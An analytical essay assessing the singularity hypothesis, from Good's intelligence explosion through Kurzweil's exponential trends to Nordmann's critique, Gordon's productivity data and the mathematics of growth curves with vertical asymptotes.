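# Critiques of the singularity hypothesis: do exponential trends and converging technologies imply a discontinuity?

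## What the singularity hypothesis claims

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology or machine intelligence advances so fast that it causes a discontinuity in human history. The singularity hypothesis is the claim that accelerating growth in some quantity (technology in general, economic output or machine intelligence) will bring about such a point. The idea began among mathematicians in the mid-twentieth century, reached the public through science fiction and popular books, and now comes up in interviews with the heads of AI companies. Critics, including the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, think its supporters have extrapolated much too far from a few steep trends. Supporters reply that technologies that improve one another, above all AI that helps build better AI, could still bring rapid, unpredictable change.

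Proponents and critics often misunderstand each other because "singularity" refers to several claims that need different evidence. The claims are easiest to tell apart in chronological order.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x has a singularity at zero because it grows past any limit as x shrinks towards zero. The earliest known use of the word for human history is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memoir of the mathematician by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technical progress and changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. He was paraphrasing, and he dated neither the conversation nor the singularity. He did not mention intelligent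 machines in this passage. The subject seems to have been civilisation at large, since he quotes von Neumann's worry in the previous sentence that humanity might lose its present curiosity about science.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control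 it.

Good (1962) had sketched the same process starting from a less intelligent machine. He suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times more to reach that of a baby, and only a little more to reach that of the baby Newton. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Neither passage gives a reason why the second round of improvement should be as large, or come as quickly, as the first. If each better design is harder to find than the last, the explosion could slow and stop.

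Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the term "singularity." In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He admitted that AI enthusiasts had already been making such predictions for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence emerged before 2005 or after 2030. He described four possible routes to it: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could do so, or people could get there through close links with computers or through biology. Three of the four depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his dates mostly on the steady improvement of hardware up to then.

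Vinge argued from a comparison with animals. Natural selection favours new behaviours that help animals survive, while people can test behaviours in their heads, often thousands of times faster. He reasoned that minds able to run these tests faster still would bring a similar speedup, and that they could work on creating even more intelligent minds. He distinguished a mind that only thinks faster than ours ("weak superhumanity") from one that thinks better. A dog's mind running at very high speed, he wrote, might not reach any human insight in a thousand years. He expected the better kind of mind to matter most, but found it hard to say what it would be like.

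That difficulty is Vinge's own contribution. He describes the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had already met it as an "opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations led to something they could not imagine in the near future. If he was wrong, he wrote, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. There would be very powerful machines, but without anything ever "waking up".

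The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his case on measured trends of exponential growth, or growth by a constant percentage, so that the doubling time stays the same. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) explains this with the story of the inventor of chess, who asks his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and double again on each later square. Halfway through, the inventor has about 4 billion grains, the yield of a large field. By the last square he has 18 million trillion, which would require fields covering twice the surface of the Earth. The growth rate is the same throughout, but the second half of the board looks like an explosion to someone who expects steady addition.

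Moore's law is the best-known real example of an exponential trend. In the 1970s, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore observed that engineers were doubling the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do a computer's work) on a chip about every two years. The law summarizes what the industry achieved, and no law of physics requires the trend to continue. Kurzweil himself expected it to end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide.

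Ray Kurzweil argued that the limits of any single computing method would not matter much. Each method follows an S-curve, in which growth looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. But he expected a new method to take over whenever an old one ran out, so that growth across the whole series would stay exponential. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, from mechanical devices through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to chips. The computing speed a dollar could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Because the percentage growth rate was itself rising, the growth was faster than exponential.

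Kurzweil offers a small model of why. Let $W$ be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and suppose that computing power per dollar rises in step with it. If better computers help people to learn how to build the next ones, then

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = cW,$$

which is ordinary exponential growth. Now let $N$, the money people spend on computing, grow exponentially too. Then

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = cNW,$$

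and the percentage growth rate, $cN$, climbs year after year. Even so, $W$ has a finite value at every date.

The "law of accelerating returns" extends this from computers to all technology, and to evolution, on the ground that each stage makes the tools for the next. Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. This figure follows if each decade's rate is twice that of the one before, starting at double the year-2000 rate: 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. However, "progress" is much less clearly a single thing with a measurable rate than the price of a calculation is.

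In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described the singularity as a period of change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He thought technology was just reaching the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable. A pure exponential has no knee, however, because the year in which it seems to bend depends on the scale of the chart's vertical axis. In answer to questions about the book, Kurzweil set the date at 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, found it unclear why that multiple should mark the singularity, since the human-level machines he expected years earlier would surely be disruptive enough. The publisher's description of Kurzweil's 2024 sequel also gives the year 2045,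 but as the date of a millionfold gain for people who connect their brains to AI.

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the singularity would result from the interplay of many technological revolutions, not from computation alone. His argument relies on the idea of technological convergence, the merging of fields so that advances in one help the others. The fields were originally nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, which a 2002 report grouped together.

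### Three versions of the claim

Kurzweil's version is accelerating change, in which technology follows steepening curves that can be used to predict roughly what will arrive when. Vinge's is an unpredictable future, in which minds greater than ours take over invention and our forecasts become unreliable. Good's is the intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines. Supporters often conflate the three. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for instance, use "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" for the same chain of events, from human-level AI to systems far more intelligent than humanity as a whole.

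The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007 that the versions do not fit together as well as this suggests. Kurzweil predicts that computing power equal to one human brain will cost $1,000 in about 2023 and one cent in about 2037, and that computing power equal to the whole human race will cost $1,000 in about 2049. He also insists that people can already make meaningful statements about life after the singularity. If he is right, the singularity does not make everything after it unpredictable. An intelligence explosion could follow decades of slow and irregular progress if one late discovery allowed machines to take over their own design. Progress could also keep accelerating for a long time with people doing all the designing. A chart of chip prices is therefore good evidence on the first version and rather weak evidence on the third.

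In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) takes a general form of the hypothesis from a 2012 essay collection edited by Amnon Eden and colleagues. A singularity hypothesis specifies a quantity, claims that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and claims that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. The quantity Thorstad considers is the general intelligence of self-improving AI systems. He is willing to grant that the notion of general intelligence makes sense and that machines may come near the human level. He disputes the accelerating growth, chiefly because good ideas tend to get harder to find.

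"Accelerated" can refer to absolute or relative growth. If a quantity goes from 1 to 2 to 4 in equal steps of time, its absolute growth speeds up, from a gain of 1 to a gain of 2, but its relative growth is constant at 100 per cent a step. An exponential curve accelerates only in the absolute sense, and it can be slow. Thorstad calculates that intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold at 2 per cent a year, and twenty years if it doubled every two years.

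Most writers who model an intelligence explosion assume hyperbolic growth, which is fast enough to reach infinity in a finite time. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 model, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. The growth also has to last. The philosopher David Chalmers has in mind a machine as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse, so a few years of improvement would not be enough, however fast it was.

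### Three senses of "discontinuity"

The last part of the formulation, "discontinuity", is the most ambiguous because people use the word for at least three different things. The first is a vertical asymptote, where a curve goes to infinity at a finite date. The second is a trend break, which is a lasting change in a growth rate or a sudden jump equal to many years of usual progress. The third is a historical rupture, which is social change so fast or so deep that people can no longer use earlier experience to make predictions, whatever the shape of the curve.

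Any of them can occur without the other two. Suppose the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, and so on, each doubling taking half as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months, so the curve has a vertical asymptote at month 24, though physical limits would prevent a real computer from getting there. The growth rate keeps rising, but along one unbroken curve, so no date marks a trend break. If people use the extra speed only for sharper video games, there is no historical rupture either.

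A trend break would occur if a new kind of chip permanently shortened the doubling time to one year, after it had been two years for as long as anyone had kept records. The number would still be finite at every date, and if the chip led only to better games, society would carry on much as before.

In the final case, the doubling time stays at two years throughout. One ordinary doubling makes machines cheaper than people at most paid work, and within a few years wages, schools and elections no longer work as anyone's experience would suggest. This is a historical rupture, but an economist who looked only at the price of computing would see nothing unusual.

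Kurzweil's singularity belongs with the last case, a historical rupture. He concedes that from a mathematical perspective "there is no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth rates remain finite. The break is in how events will appear to people whose minds have not changed. So showing that no real quantity can go to infinity, which is easy, does not refute him. His exponential charts also do not establish a rupture unless something connects the plotted quantity to how people live. Vinge claims a historical rupture too, but he expects a trend break with it because he thinks the runaway will probably be faster than any technical revolution so far.

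### How people use the word in 2026

Public use of the word has become looser as AI has improved. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk then posted that the singularity had arrived. On 25 July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that we are now in it, though he described the transition as part of one exponential with no single tipping point. Taken literally, his description rules out both the vertical asymptote and the trend break, so he would have to mean a historical rupture or something milder.

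But Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, called such talk "made up", according to The Week's August 2026 round-up of the dispute, *Have we reached the AI singularity?* In the same article, Bostrom compared the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, a boundary beyond which nothing can return, but which someone falling through would not notice when crossing it. He saw the "first stirrings" of AI that improves itself, but also systems that do not keep learning from their work. If the comparison holds, the feeling that life goes on as usual is poor evidence that the singularity has not begun, though it does not support the claim that it has, either.

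The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tried several definitions and found that none had been met. One was technology beyond human control, but people can still switch the systems off. Another was the merging of humans with machines, which has not happened. A third was a point where nobody can see ahead, and he thought we had not reached that either. Good's definition requires a machine far beyond any person, but by Marcus's count the AI of July 2026 could do at most two of the ten tasks he had listed for a bet about machines at the level of the best humans.

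These arguments vary in strength. Marcus also points out that companies are rehiring staff they had replaced with AI. This is evidence against a sudden end to human work, but it has little bearing on whether AI is speeding up AI research. The count of two in ten is one critic's reading of a fast-moving field. The complaint about definitions depends on neither point. Marcus allows that "foothills" is a safer word than the others, and he is right, partly because Hassabis gives no date or measure that could prove it wrong.

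## Nordmann's critique of the singularity story

Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, accused believers in the singularity of sloppy reasoning, wishful thinking and irresponsibility. Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt Technical University, wrote the essay for a special report on the singularity in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. It is a few pages long and makes six arguments without separating them.

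Four of Nordmann's six arguments concern technological progress itself. He argues that technology has not sped up, and that the steep growth of the economy since about 1750 does not show that it has. He also argues that we cannot use the trend in computer chips to predict how fast medicine or brain science will advance, and that better devices achieve little while the knowledge needed to use them grows slowly. If these arguments are right, a discontinuity is less likely. The other two arguments concern the people who discuss the singularity. Nordmann thinks that specialists have stopped checking one another's large claims, and that speculation about the far future draws attention away from present problems. Both could be true even if a singularity were ten years away.

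### Two lifetimes

Nordmann compares his own life with his grandmother's. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, the computer, most vaccines and all antibiotics. Child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 per cent in those years. Nordmann, who was born in 1956, credits his own lifetime with the information age and the contraceptive pill, but he thinks little came of the moon landings and says bio- and nanotechnologies have not affected his life at all.

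Such a list depends on who draws it up. One reader of the online version answered with dozens of changes since 1957, including pacemakers, brain scans, container shipping and satellite navigation. He wrote that he had started with the same impression as Nordmann but lost it as the list grew. Neither man had a rule for what counts as one invention, or for whether to date it from its development in the laboratory or from its everyday use. Nordmann also wrongly says that deaths from cancer and stroke continue "practically unabated". In the United States, the age-adjusted death rate from stroke had fallen by more than two-thirds between 1950 and the time he wrote.

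The economist Robert Gordon offers better evidence for Nordmann's view in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014). Gordon measures labour productivity, the value of what an economy produces per hour of work, so he does not have to choose which inventions matter. US productivity grew by 2.36 per cent a year in the eight decades before 1972 and by 1.59 per cent a year in the four decades after, which lengthens its doubling time from about 30 years to 44. The exception in the later period was 1996 to 2004, when email, the web and online shopping spread and productivity grew by 2.54 per cent a year. Growth then fell to 1.33 per cent a year between 2004 and 2013, even as people bought smartphones and tablets.

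Gordon points out that anyone who says technology is accelerating should expect productivity growth to rise each decade, but the figures to 2013 show the opposite. In his Prospect essay *The end of economic growth*, he adds that progress in food, clothing, shelter, transport and health has slowed since 1970. He also cites a narrower measure, total factor productivity, which tracks output growth beyond what extra labour and capital account for. Its growth since 1970 has been barely a third of the rate between 1920 and 1970.

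Optimists reply that the statistics leave out much of what people gain from free information and entertainment online. Gordon answers that the statistics have always left things out, such as the benefit of clearing horses and their manure from city streets when motor vehicles replaced them between 1900 and 1930. The size of the slowdown strengthens his answer. Had productivity kept growing at 2.36 per cent after 1972, it would have been about 36 per cent higher by 2013 than it was. To close that gap, the uncounted benefits of the digital age would have to be worth more than a third of everything the country produces, on top of whatever the statistics used to miss.

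I find one of his other arguments less convincing.

The Bush Center's *Gordon's Challenge to Growth Believers* describes how Gordon asks audiences to choose between keeping everything invented before 2002 and keeping everything invented since then but giving up running water and indoor toilets. Audiences laugh, because nearly everyone would keep the toilets. But the choice compares about ten years of invention with all the centuries before them. A fair test of whether progress has slowed would compare two periods of equal length.

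Nordmann was right that progress had not accelerated, as measured by living standards in the United States up to 2013. The slowdown Gordon describes is also a break in trend, but a downward one. It is evidence against Kurzweil's claim that all technology accelerates, but hardly any evidence against Good's intelligence explosion. As the reader who listed the changes since 1957 recognized, past acceleration would support the idea of a singularity, but the idea does not require it. Nordmann mentions machines that perfect themselves in his second paragraph but never argues that they are impossible.

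Gordon also challenges the claim that the future is unpredictable. He cites forecasts from 1863, 1875, 1900, 1939 and 1949 that described in some detail many of the main inventions of the next 50 to 100 years. These examples show that long-range forecasting can succeed, but not how often it does, because Gordon chose them knowing what happened next. The forecasters also did not have to allow for inventors more intelligent than people, which is Vinge's reason for expecting forecasts to fail.

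The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, wrote *What Singularity?* in reply to Nordmann. It grants that a middle-class family of the 1950s lived about as comfortably as one does today, but argues that science and computing kept advancing while public opposition stopped visible applications such as nuclear power. On this view, unused knowledge has piled up, and a more willing society could turn it into huge advances "almost overnight", which would break the trend. However, the reply does not measure the unused knowledge, and one of its examples of recent science, a workable theory of quantum electrodynamics, dates from the late 1940s, before Nordmann was born.

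### Capitalism and the productivity chart

Nordmann thinks belief in acceleration comes from a chart of productivity since the dawn of humanity, on which the line rises very gradually until around 1750 and then shoots almost straight up. He attributes the rise to capitalism, an economic system that depends on growth. He says that new markets and a finer division of labour made people richer, and that neither is the same as technological progress.

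He is right that output and technology are different quantities. A village can produce more with the same oven by letting the best baker do all the baking. But he doesn't estimate how much of the growth since 1750 came from such specialization, and its effect is hard to separate from that of new technology, since larger markets also make invention more profitable. Gordon himself credits much of American growth up to 1972 to the inventions of 1870 to 1900.

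The argument also weakens Nordmann's comparison of lifetimes. If rising productivity is poor evidence that technology sped up after 1750, then slowing productivity is poor evidence that it slowed down after 1972. Total factor productivity is only slightly better evidence, because it also rises when people organize work better. Anyone who uses Gordon's figures against Kurzweil has to accept that productivity is at least some evidence of technological change.

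The rise after 1750 would still be a break even if a change of economic system caused it. If Nordmann's description of the chart is right, growth sped up enormously and stayed fast, and people's lives changed with it. His explanation may even help proponents of the singularity hypothesis, since it means that something other than a particular invention can change the growth rate of a whole economy, though it leaves open whether anything could do so again.

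### Moore's law outside the chip factory

Nordmann's best-known charge is that believers in the singularity extrapolate an extrapolation. They extend Moore's law indefinitely, although the chip makers who used it as an industry road map always expected to reach physical limits. Then they apply the same curve to nanotechnology, biotechnology and the cognitive sciences.

The objection about physical limits does not quite fit Kurzweil, who expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and other computing methods to take over. The objection to applying the curve to other fields is much stronger. Engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip by making transistors smaller. That process gives no reason to expect knowledge of the brain to double at the same pace, or at any steady pace, so a forecast about another field needs data from that field.

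Nordmann's main example, brain-computer interfaces, shows how little data people sometimes extrapolated from. These devices turn signals from a person's brain into commands for a computer. In *If and Then*, a longer paper on the ethics of nanotechnology, Nordmann (2007) quotes the draft minutes of a 2006 workshop on these devices. Totally immobilized patients were learning to spell words on a screen by concentrating. They could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, a minute in 2006. At a similar rate of progress, according to the minutes, communication might be about as fast as natural speech by 2020.

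People speak at about 150 words a minute. At six characters a word, including the space, and Nordmann's eight bits a letter, that is roughly 7,000 bits a minute. The table starts from 40 bits in 2006 and applies four readings of "a similar rate of progress".

| Assumption after 2006 | Bits a minute in 2020 | Reaches 7,000 in about |
|---|---|---|
| Same yearly gain as in 2002–2006 (9.5 bits) | 173 | 2739 |
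| Doubling every two years | 5,100 | 2021 |
| Doubling every 18 months | 25,800 | 2017 |
| Same doubling time as in 2002–2006 (11 months) | 1.4 million | 2013 |

Two measurements are not enough to show which row is right. With a constant yearly gain, patients would need more than seven centuries to catch up with speech. With a constant doubling time, they would have caught up by 2013, and by 2020 they would be communicating about 200 times faster than anyone can talk. The workshop's date fits neither projection from its own data, but it fits a doubling time of about two years, the pace of Moore's law. The quoted minutes give no calculation, but the participants seem to have assumed that brain implants would improve at the pace of computer chips, as Nordmann suspected.

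In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford University reported decoding the attempted speech of a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly. Their system produced 62 words a minute from a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with about one word in four wrong. By the same conversion, that is about 3,000 bits a minute. The projection for 2023 is about 200 bits a minute with a constant yearly gain and 13.5 million with a constant doubling time. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man with a similar implant could hold conversations at about 32 words a minute, with 97.5 per cent of the words correct.

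The forecast of natural speed by 2020 was wrong. In 2023, the Stanford system ran at about two-fifths of the speed of speech and made many mistakes. But progress had been far faster than a straight line through the early figures would suggest, so anyone who took Nordmann's criticism as a reason to expect only small, steady gains would also have been wrong.

### The slow step

Nordmann doubted the forecast because patients had to concentrate hard to send each bit, which made the procedure much more tedious than talking, and a faster computer would not change that. He thought researchers would need to know far more about how particular thoughts correspond to physical processes in the brain to remove the effort. In the 2007 paper he goes further and says that no existing trend leads from controlling a device by concentration to communicating thoughts. If, as some theories hold, meaning exists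 only among people who share a language, nobody could find a thought's meaning by looking inside one person's head.

Engineers avoided this obstacle without solving it. In the 2023 study, the woman tried to say each sentence, and the computer decoded the words from activity in brain areas involved in moving the mouth and face. This didn't require discovering what a thought is, so Nordmann was wrong to assume that only a theory of thought could overcome the effort of concentration. His case against the more extravagant hope that such devices would be faster than speech is stronger, because a system that decodes attempts to speak can hardly go faster than speaking.

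Nordmann is less careful with his other evidence for that hope. In *Singular Simplicity* he quotes a 2002 US government report on converging technologies as saying that "such methods" could sometimes replace spoken language when speed matters. His fuller quotation from 2007 shows the sentence is about "visual communication".

His second example is the lab on a chip, a small device that makes many measurements from one drop of blood. Some ethicists worried that doctors would soon be warning patients of future diseases that nobody could cure. Nordmann replies that doctors already have more measurements than they can use, and that predicting a disease requires advances in pathology and physiology as well as a better chip. *Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) argues that more data don't improve diagnosis unless researchers can link the measurements causally to a disease.

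A small calculation supports them. Suppose a laboratory flags any result outside the range that covers 95 per cent of healthy people. A healthy person who has 20 such tests can expect one false alarm, and one who has 1,000 can expect 50. A chip that makes fifty times as many measurements would therefore produce fifty times as many false alarms, and doctors could not tell which flagged results mattered until slower research had caught up.

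In both examples the slow step is a bottleneck, an input or task that limits the whole process because it does not speed up with the rest. Of Nordmann's arguments, this one applies most directly to an intelligence explosion. A machine that designs better machines still needs someone or something to build and test them, and faster design will not help much if those steps stay slow. But the speech implants show that a bottleneck may limit only one method. Nordmann's point would support a forecast only if the slow step were unavoidable, and he does not show this for machine intelligence.

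### Why specialists believe one another

Nordmann also argues that such weak extrapolations persuade intelligent people because experts are sceptical of extraordinary claims in their own field but cannot check claims in someone else's. When an electronics engineer, a physiologist and a cognitive scientist work together, each has to take the others' statements on trust. They also all want funding and hope that their own work will have wonderful effects when combined with the rest, so none of them has much reason to object.

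The workshop minutes are a good illustration. According to Nordmann, they contain neither a claim that the trend would hold nor any doubt about it, so a forecast resting on two measurements went unchallenged. But this is one example, and he offers no survey or comparison to show that the problem is common. His idea could be tested by asking specialists and outsiders the same question about a field and seeing whether the outsiders expect faster progress.

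Even if Nordmann is right about how belief in the singularity spreads, the belief could still be true, because people can accept a correct forecast for bad reasons. Nordmann himself relies on chip makers when he says that Moore's law will meet physical limits, and that doesn't weaken his claim. His argument is weaker in a footnote to the 2007 paper, where he suggests that readers would trust Kurzweil's charts less if they knew that Kurzweil believed he had aged only two years in sixteen. That might be a reason to check the charts, but readers can't judge them without checking.

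### "If and Then" and Roache's reply

Nordmann's 2007 paper gives the fullest version of his complaint about speculation, criticizing what he calls the "if and then". A writer begins with a technology that might be possible and moves to a consequence that seems to need attention now. In doing so, the writer stops treating the technology as hypothetical, and readers prepare for something that may never happen.

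His clearest example concerns ageing. If people were ever able to conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts that research can bring immortality within a relevant period is already complicit in murder. This turns a question about what people should do if a treatment exists into a demand that they support research now, however small its chance of success.

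Nordmann finds a related mistake in a 2006 essay by Nick Bostrom. Bostrom wrote that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and that people should therefore consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann accuses him of moving from "we cannot be certain" to "both outcomes are equally probable". That reading is a little unfair, because in the passage Nordmann quotes, Bostrom asks people to consider the possibility without giving it a probability. But Nordmann is right that uncertainty alone is a poor reason to study one possibility rather than another, because there are far too many things that nobody can rule out.

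Nordmann gives three reasons for resisting the "if and then". It makes remote possibilities look like forecasts. It uses up ethical concern, which he regards as scarce. And it leads to questions that make no sense, because people cannot really imagine being something other than what they are. Vinge makes a similar point when he says that nobody can picture the world beyond the singularity, but he takes it as a warning about the future, while Nordmann takes it as a reason to talk about something else. In a footnote, Nordmann allows that some people may welcome a singularity because it would surprise them.

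The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that ethicists cannot avoid speculation. If they discussed only what was already happening or very likely, she argued, scientists would have no ethical guidance about where their work might lead. She also pointed out that people's sense of what is likely depends partly on what they want and what is familiar, which makes it an unreliable way to choose what to discuss. She argued that ethicists should work on whatever matters most, and that a terrible enough outcome can be worth preparing for even if it is very unlikely.

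Suppose one danger is certain to harm 1,000 people, while another has a one in 100 chance of harming a million. The second will probably never happen, but its expected harm is 10,000 people, ten times that of the first. If its chance were one in ten million, its expected harm would be a tenth of a person, and the first danger would matter far more. To apply Roache's principle, we have to multiply the harm by its probability, but in 2008 nobody had a reliable way to estimate the probability of a singularity. It also matters whether thinking about the danger early would change anything.

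Nordmann and Rip answered that speculating about remote possibilities takes time away from present ones. They said that while ethicists discussed machines that read thoughts, most overlooked deep-brain stimulation, which already helped patients with Parkinson's disease and could also alter their moods and even their personalities. Few ethicists had taken an interest in remote patient monitoring, which hospitals were starting to use and which was likely to change how doctors and patients deal with each other.

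This answer is reasonable, but it is closer to Roache's position than it sounds. Anyone who weighs benefits and drawbacks properly already counts the neglect of other work as a drawback. The remaining disagreement is about the figures, which Nordmann and Rip do not have. They mention more than 100 papers and reports on the ethics of nanotechnology, but do not say how many were speculative or whether their authors would otherwise have written about deep-brain stimulation.

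In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Sven Ove Hansson argues that strange examples are useful in basic moral philosophy if a principle is supposed to hold even in extreme circumstances, though he thinks philosophers need to defend that assumption. He finds unrealistic scenarios harder to justify in applied ethics, where they can do harm by diverting attention from urgent problems. Nordmann accepts a similar distinction. He does not object to imagining immortality to think about human nature, as long as nobody mistakes the exercise for foresight.

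None of this makes a singularity more or less likely. Nordmann does suggest a standard for which forecasts deserve serious attention when he discusses global warming. He says people first satisfied themselves that the warming trend was real or highly plausible, without assuming new capabilities or dramatic breakthroughs, and then looked for ways to slow it. By that standard, a forecast of a singularity needs a measured trend and a good reason to think the trend will continue for long enough.

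## Which growth curves reach a singularity

A measured trend could continue for ever without leading to a vertical asymptote. Moore's law is an example. If a quantity starts at $A_0$ and grows at a constant percentage rate $k$, its level at time $t$ is

$$A(t) = A_0e^{kt},$$

which is finite at every date, however large $k$ is. The curve has no special point either. Waiting for a time $s$ multiplies the level by $e^{ks}$, no matter when the wait begins, so moving along an exponential has the same effect as changing the units on the vertical axis. Suppose the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. A chart for 1980 to 2000 and a chart for 2000 to 2020 look identical if the second axis uses units 1,024 times as large, and both lines seem to shoot up near the right-hand edge. That is why Kurzweil's "knee of the curve" moves with the chart.

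### Growth that feeds on itself

A vertical asymptote needs stronger feedback. The usual equation is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p,$$

where the power $p$ is the growth exponent. Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{1-p}$ times as long as the one before. If $p$ is below 1, the doublings get slower: $p = 0$ gives a straight line, and $p = 1/2$ gives growth with the square of time. At $p = 1$ every doubling takes equally long, which is exponential growth. If $p$ is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. The solution is then a hyperbola,

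$$A(t) = \frac{A_0}{(1 - t/t^*)^{1/(p-1)}}, \qquad t^* = \frac{1}{(p-1)\,k\,A_0^{\,p-1}},$$

with its asymptote at $t^*$.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked at what happens as $p$ falls towards 1. With $A_0$ and $k$ both equal to 1, the asymptote is at $t = 1$ for $p = 2$, at $t = 10$ for $p = 1.1$ and at $t = 1{,}000$ for $p = 1.001$. It comes later as $p$ falls, but disappears only when $p$ is exactly 1.

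Nothing obliges a real process to follow a power of $A$. For a general rate of change $f(A)$, climbing a small step $dA$ takes a time $dA/f(A)$, so the whole climb to infinity takes

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{dA}{f(A)}.$$

If growth never stalls on the way and this integral is finite, the curve has a vertical asymptote. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the blow-up condition. He works out the growth that many different rates produce, including these:

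| Rate of change $f(A)$ | Level over time (roughly) | Vertical asymptote? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $t$ | No |
| $\sqrt{A}$ | $t^2$ | No |
| $A$ | $e^t$ | No |
| $A \log A$ | $e^{e^t}$ | No |
| $A (\log A)^2$ | $e^{1/(t^*-t)}$ | Yes |
| $A^{1.001}$ | $1/(t^*-t)^{1000}$ | Yes |
| $A^2$ | $1/(t^*-t)$ | Yes |

The integral runs to infinity, so its value depends on how fast the process grows at levels nobody has observed. Ord concludes that without a strong assumption about the form of $f$, measurements over a limited range can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out. Such measurements are still some evidence, since a process whose speed rises more than in proportion to its level is at least a candidate for an explosion.

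### Machines that speed up their own makers

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff proposed an early model of this kind, which Ord retells in round numbers. Suppose AI systems do all the research that makes computers faster, and run on those computers themselves. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on. The total is

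$$2 + 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 4 \text{ years}.$$

After ten doublings, the computers are 1,024 times as fast and 1.4 days remain before the singularity. After twenty doublings, two minutes remain, and the researchers have one minute to design, manufacture and install the next computers.

The original paper, *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), also took account of money. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years while the community of computer scientists stays the same size, and falls faster as people buy machines that can do the scientists' work. If each year's spending would buy, at the starting price, as much research capacity as the whole human community, his equations reach infinity in 4.62 years. With a tenth of the money they take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth they take 21.51 years, less than five times as long as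 with the full budget.

Solomonoff thought the infinity showed that the equations break down near that point, most likely because computing would stop getting exponentially cheaper. But he thought research capacity would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years of his middle case, which he compared to giving people a century of inventions in a single year. Based on his guesses about hardware prices, he estimated that those years would start in about 2025.

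Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that every new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people produce the knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If the computers produce it, at a rate proportional to their speed, the curve has a vertical asymptote. Moravec thought his assumption was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker ones. He found that growth is only exponential if speed is proportional to knowledge, but that the curve again has a vertical asymptote if speed is proportional to the square of knowledge.

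The programmer Hal Finney, quoted in a mailing-list reply headed *Re: Hans Moravec*, objected that returns would diminish and that ever more computers and people would be hard to coordinate. The reply itself complained that such exercises reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. Recent models start from that research instead, and they have a symbol for each of Finney's objections. The central equation, from the economist Charles Jones, is

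$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta},$$

where $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures the return to adding researchers, and is below 1 if they mostly duplicate one another's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

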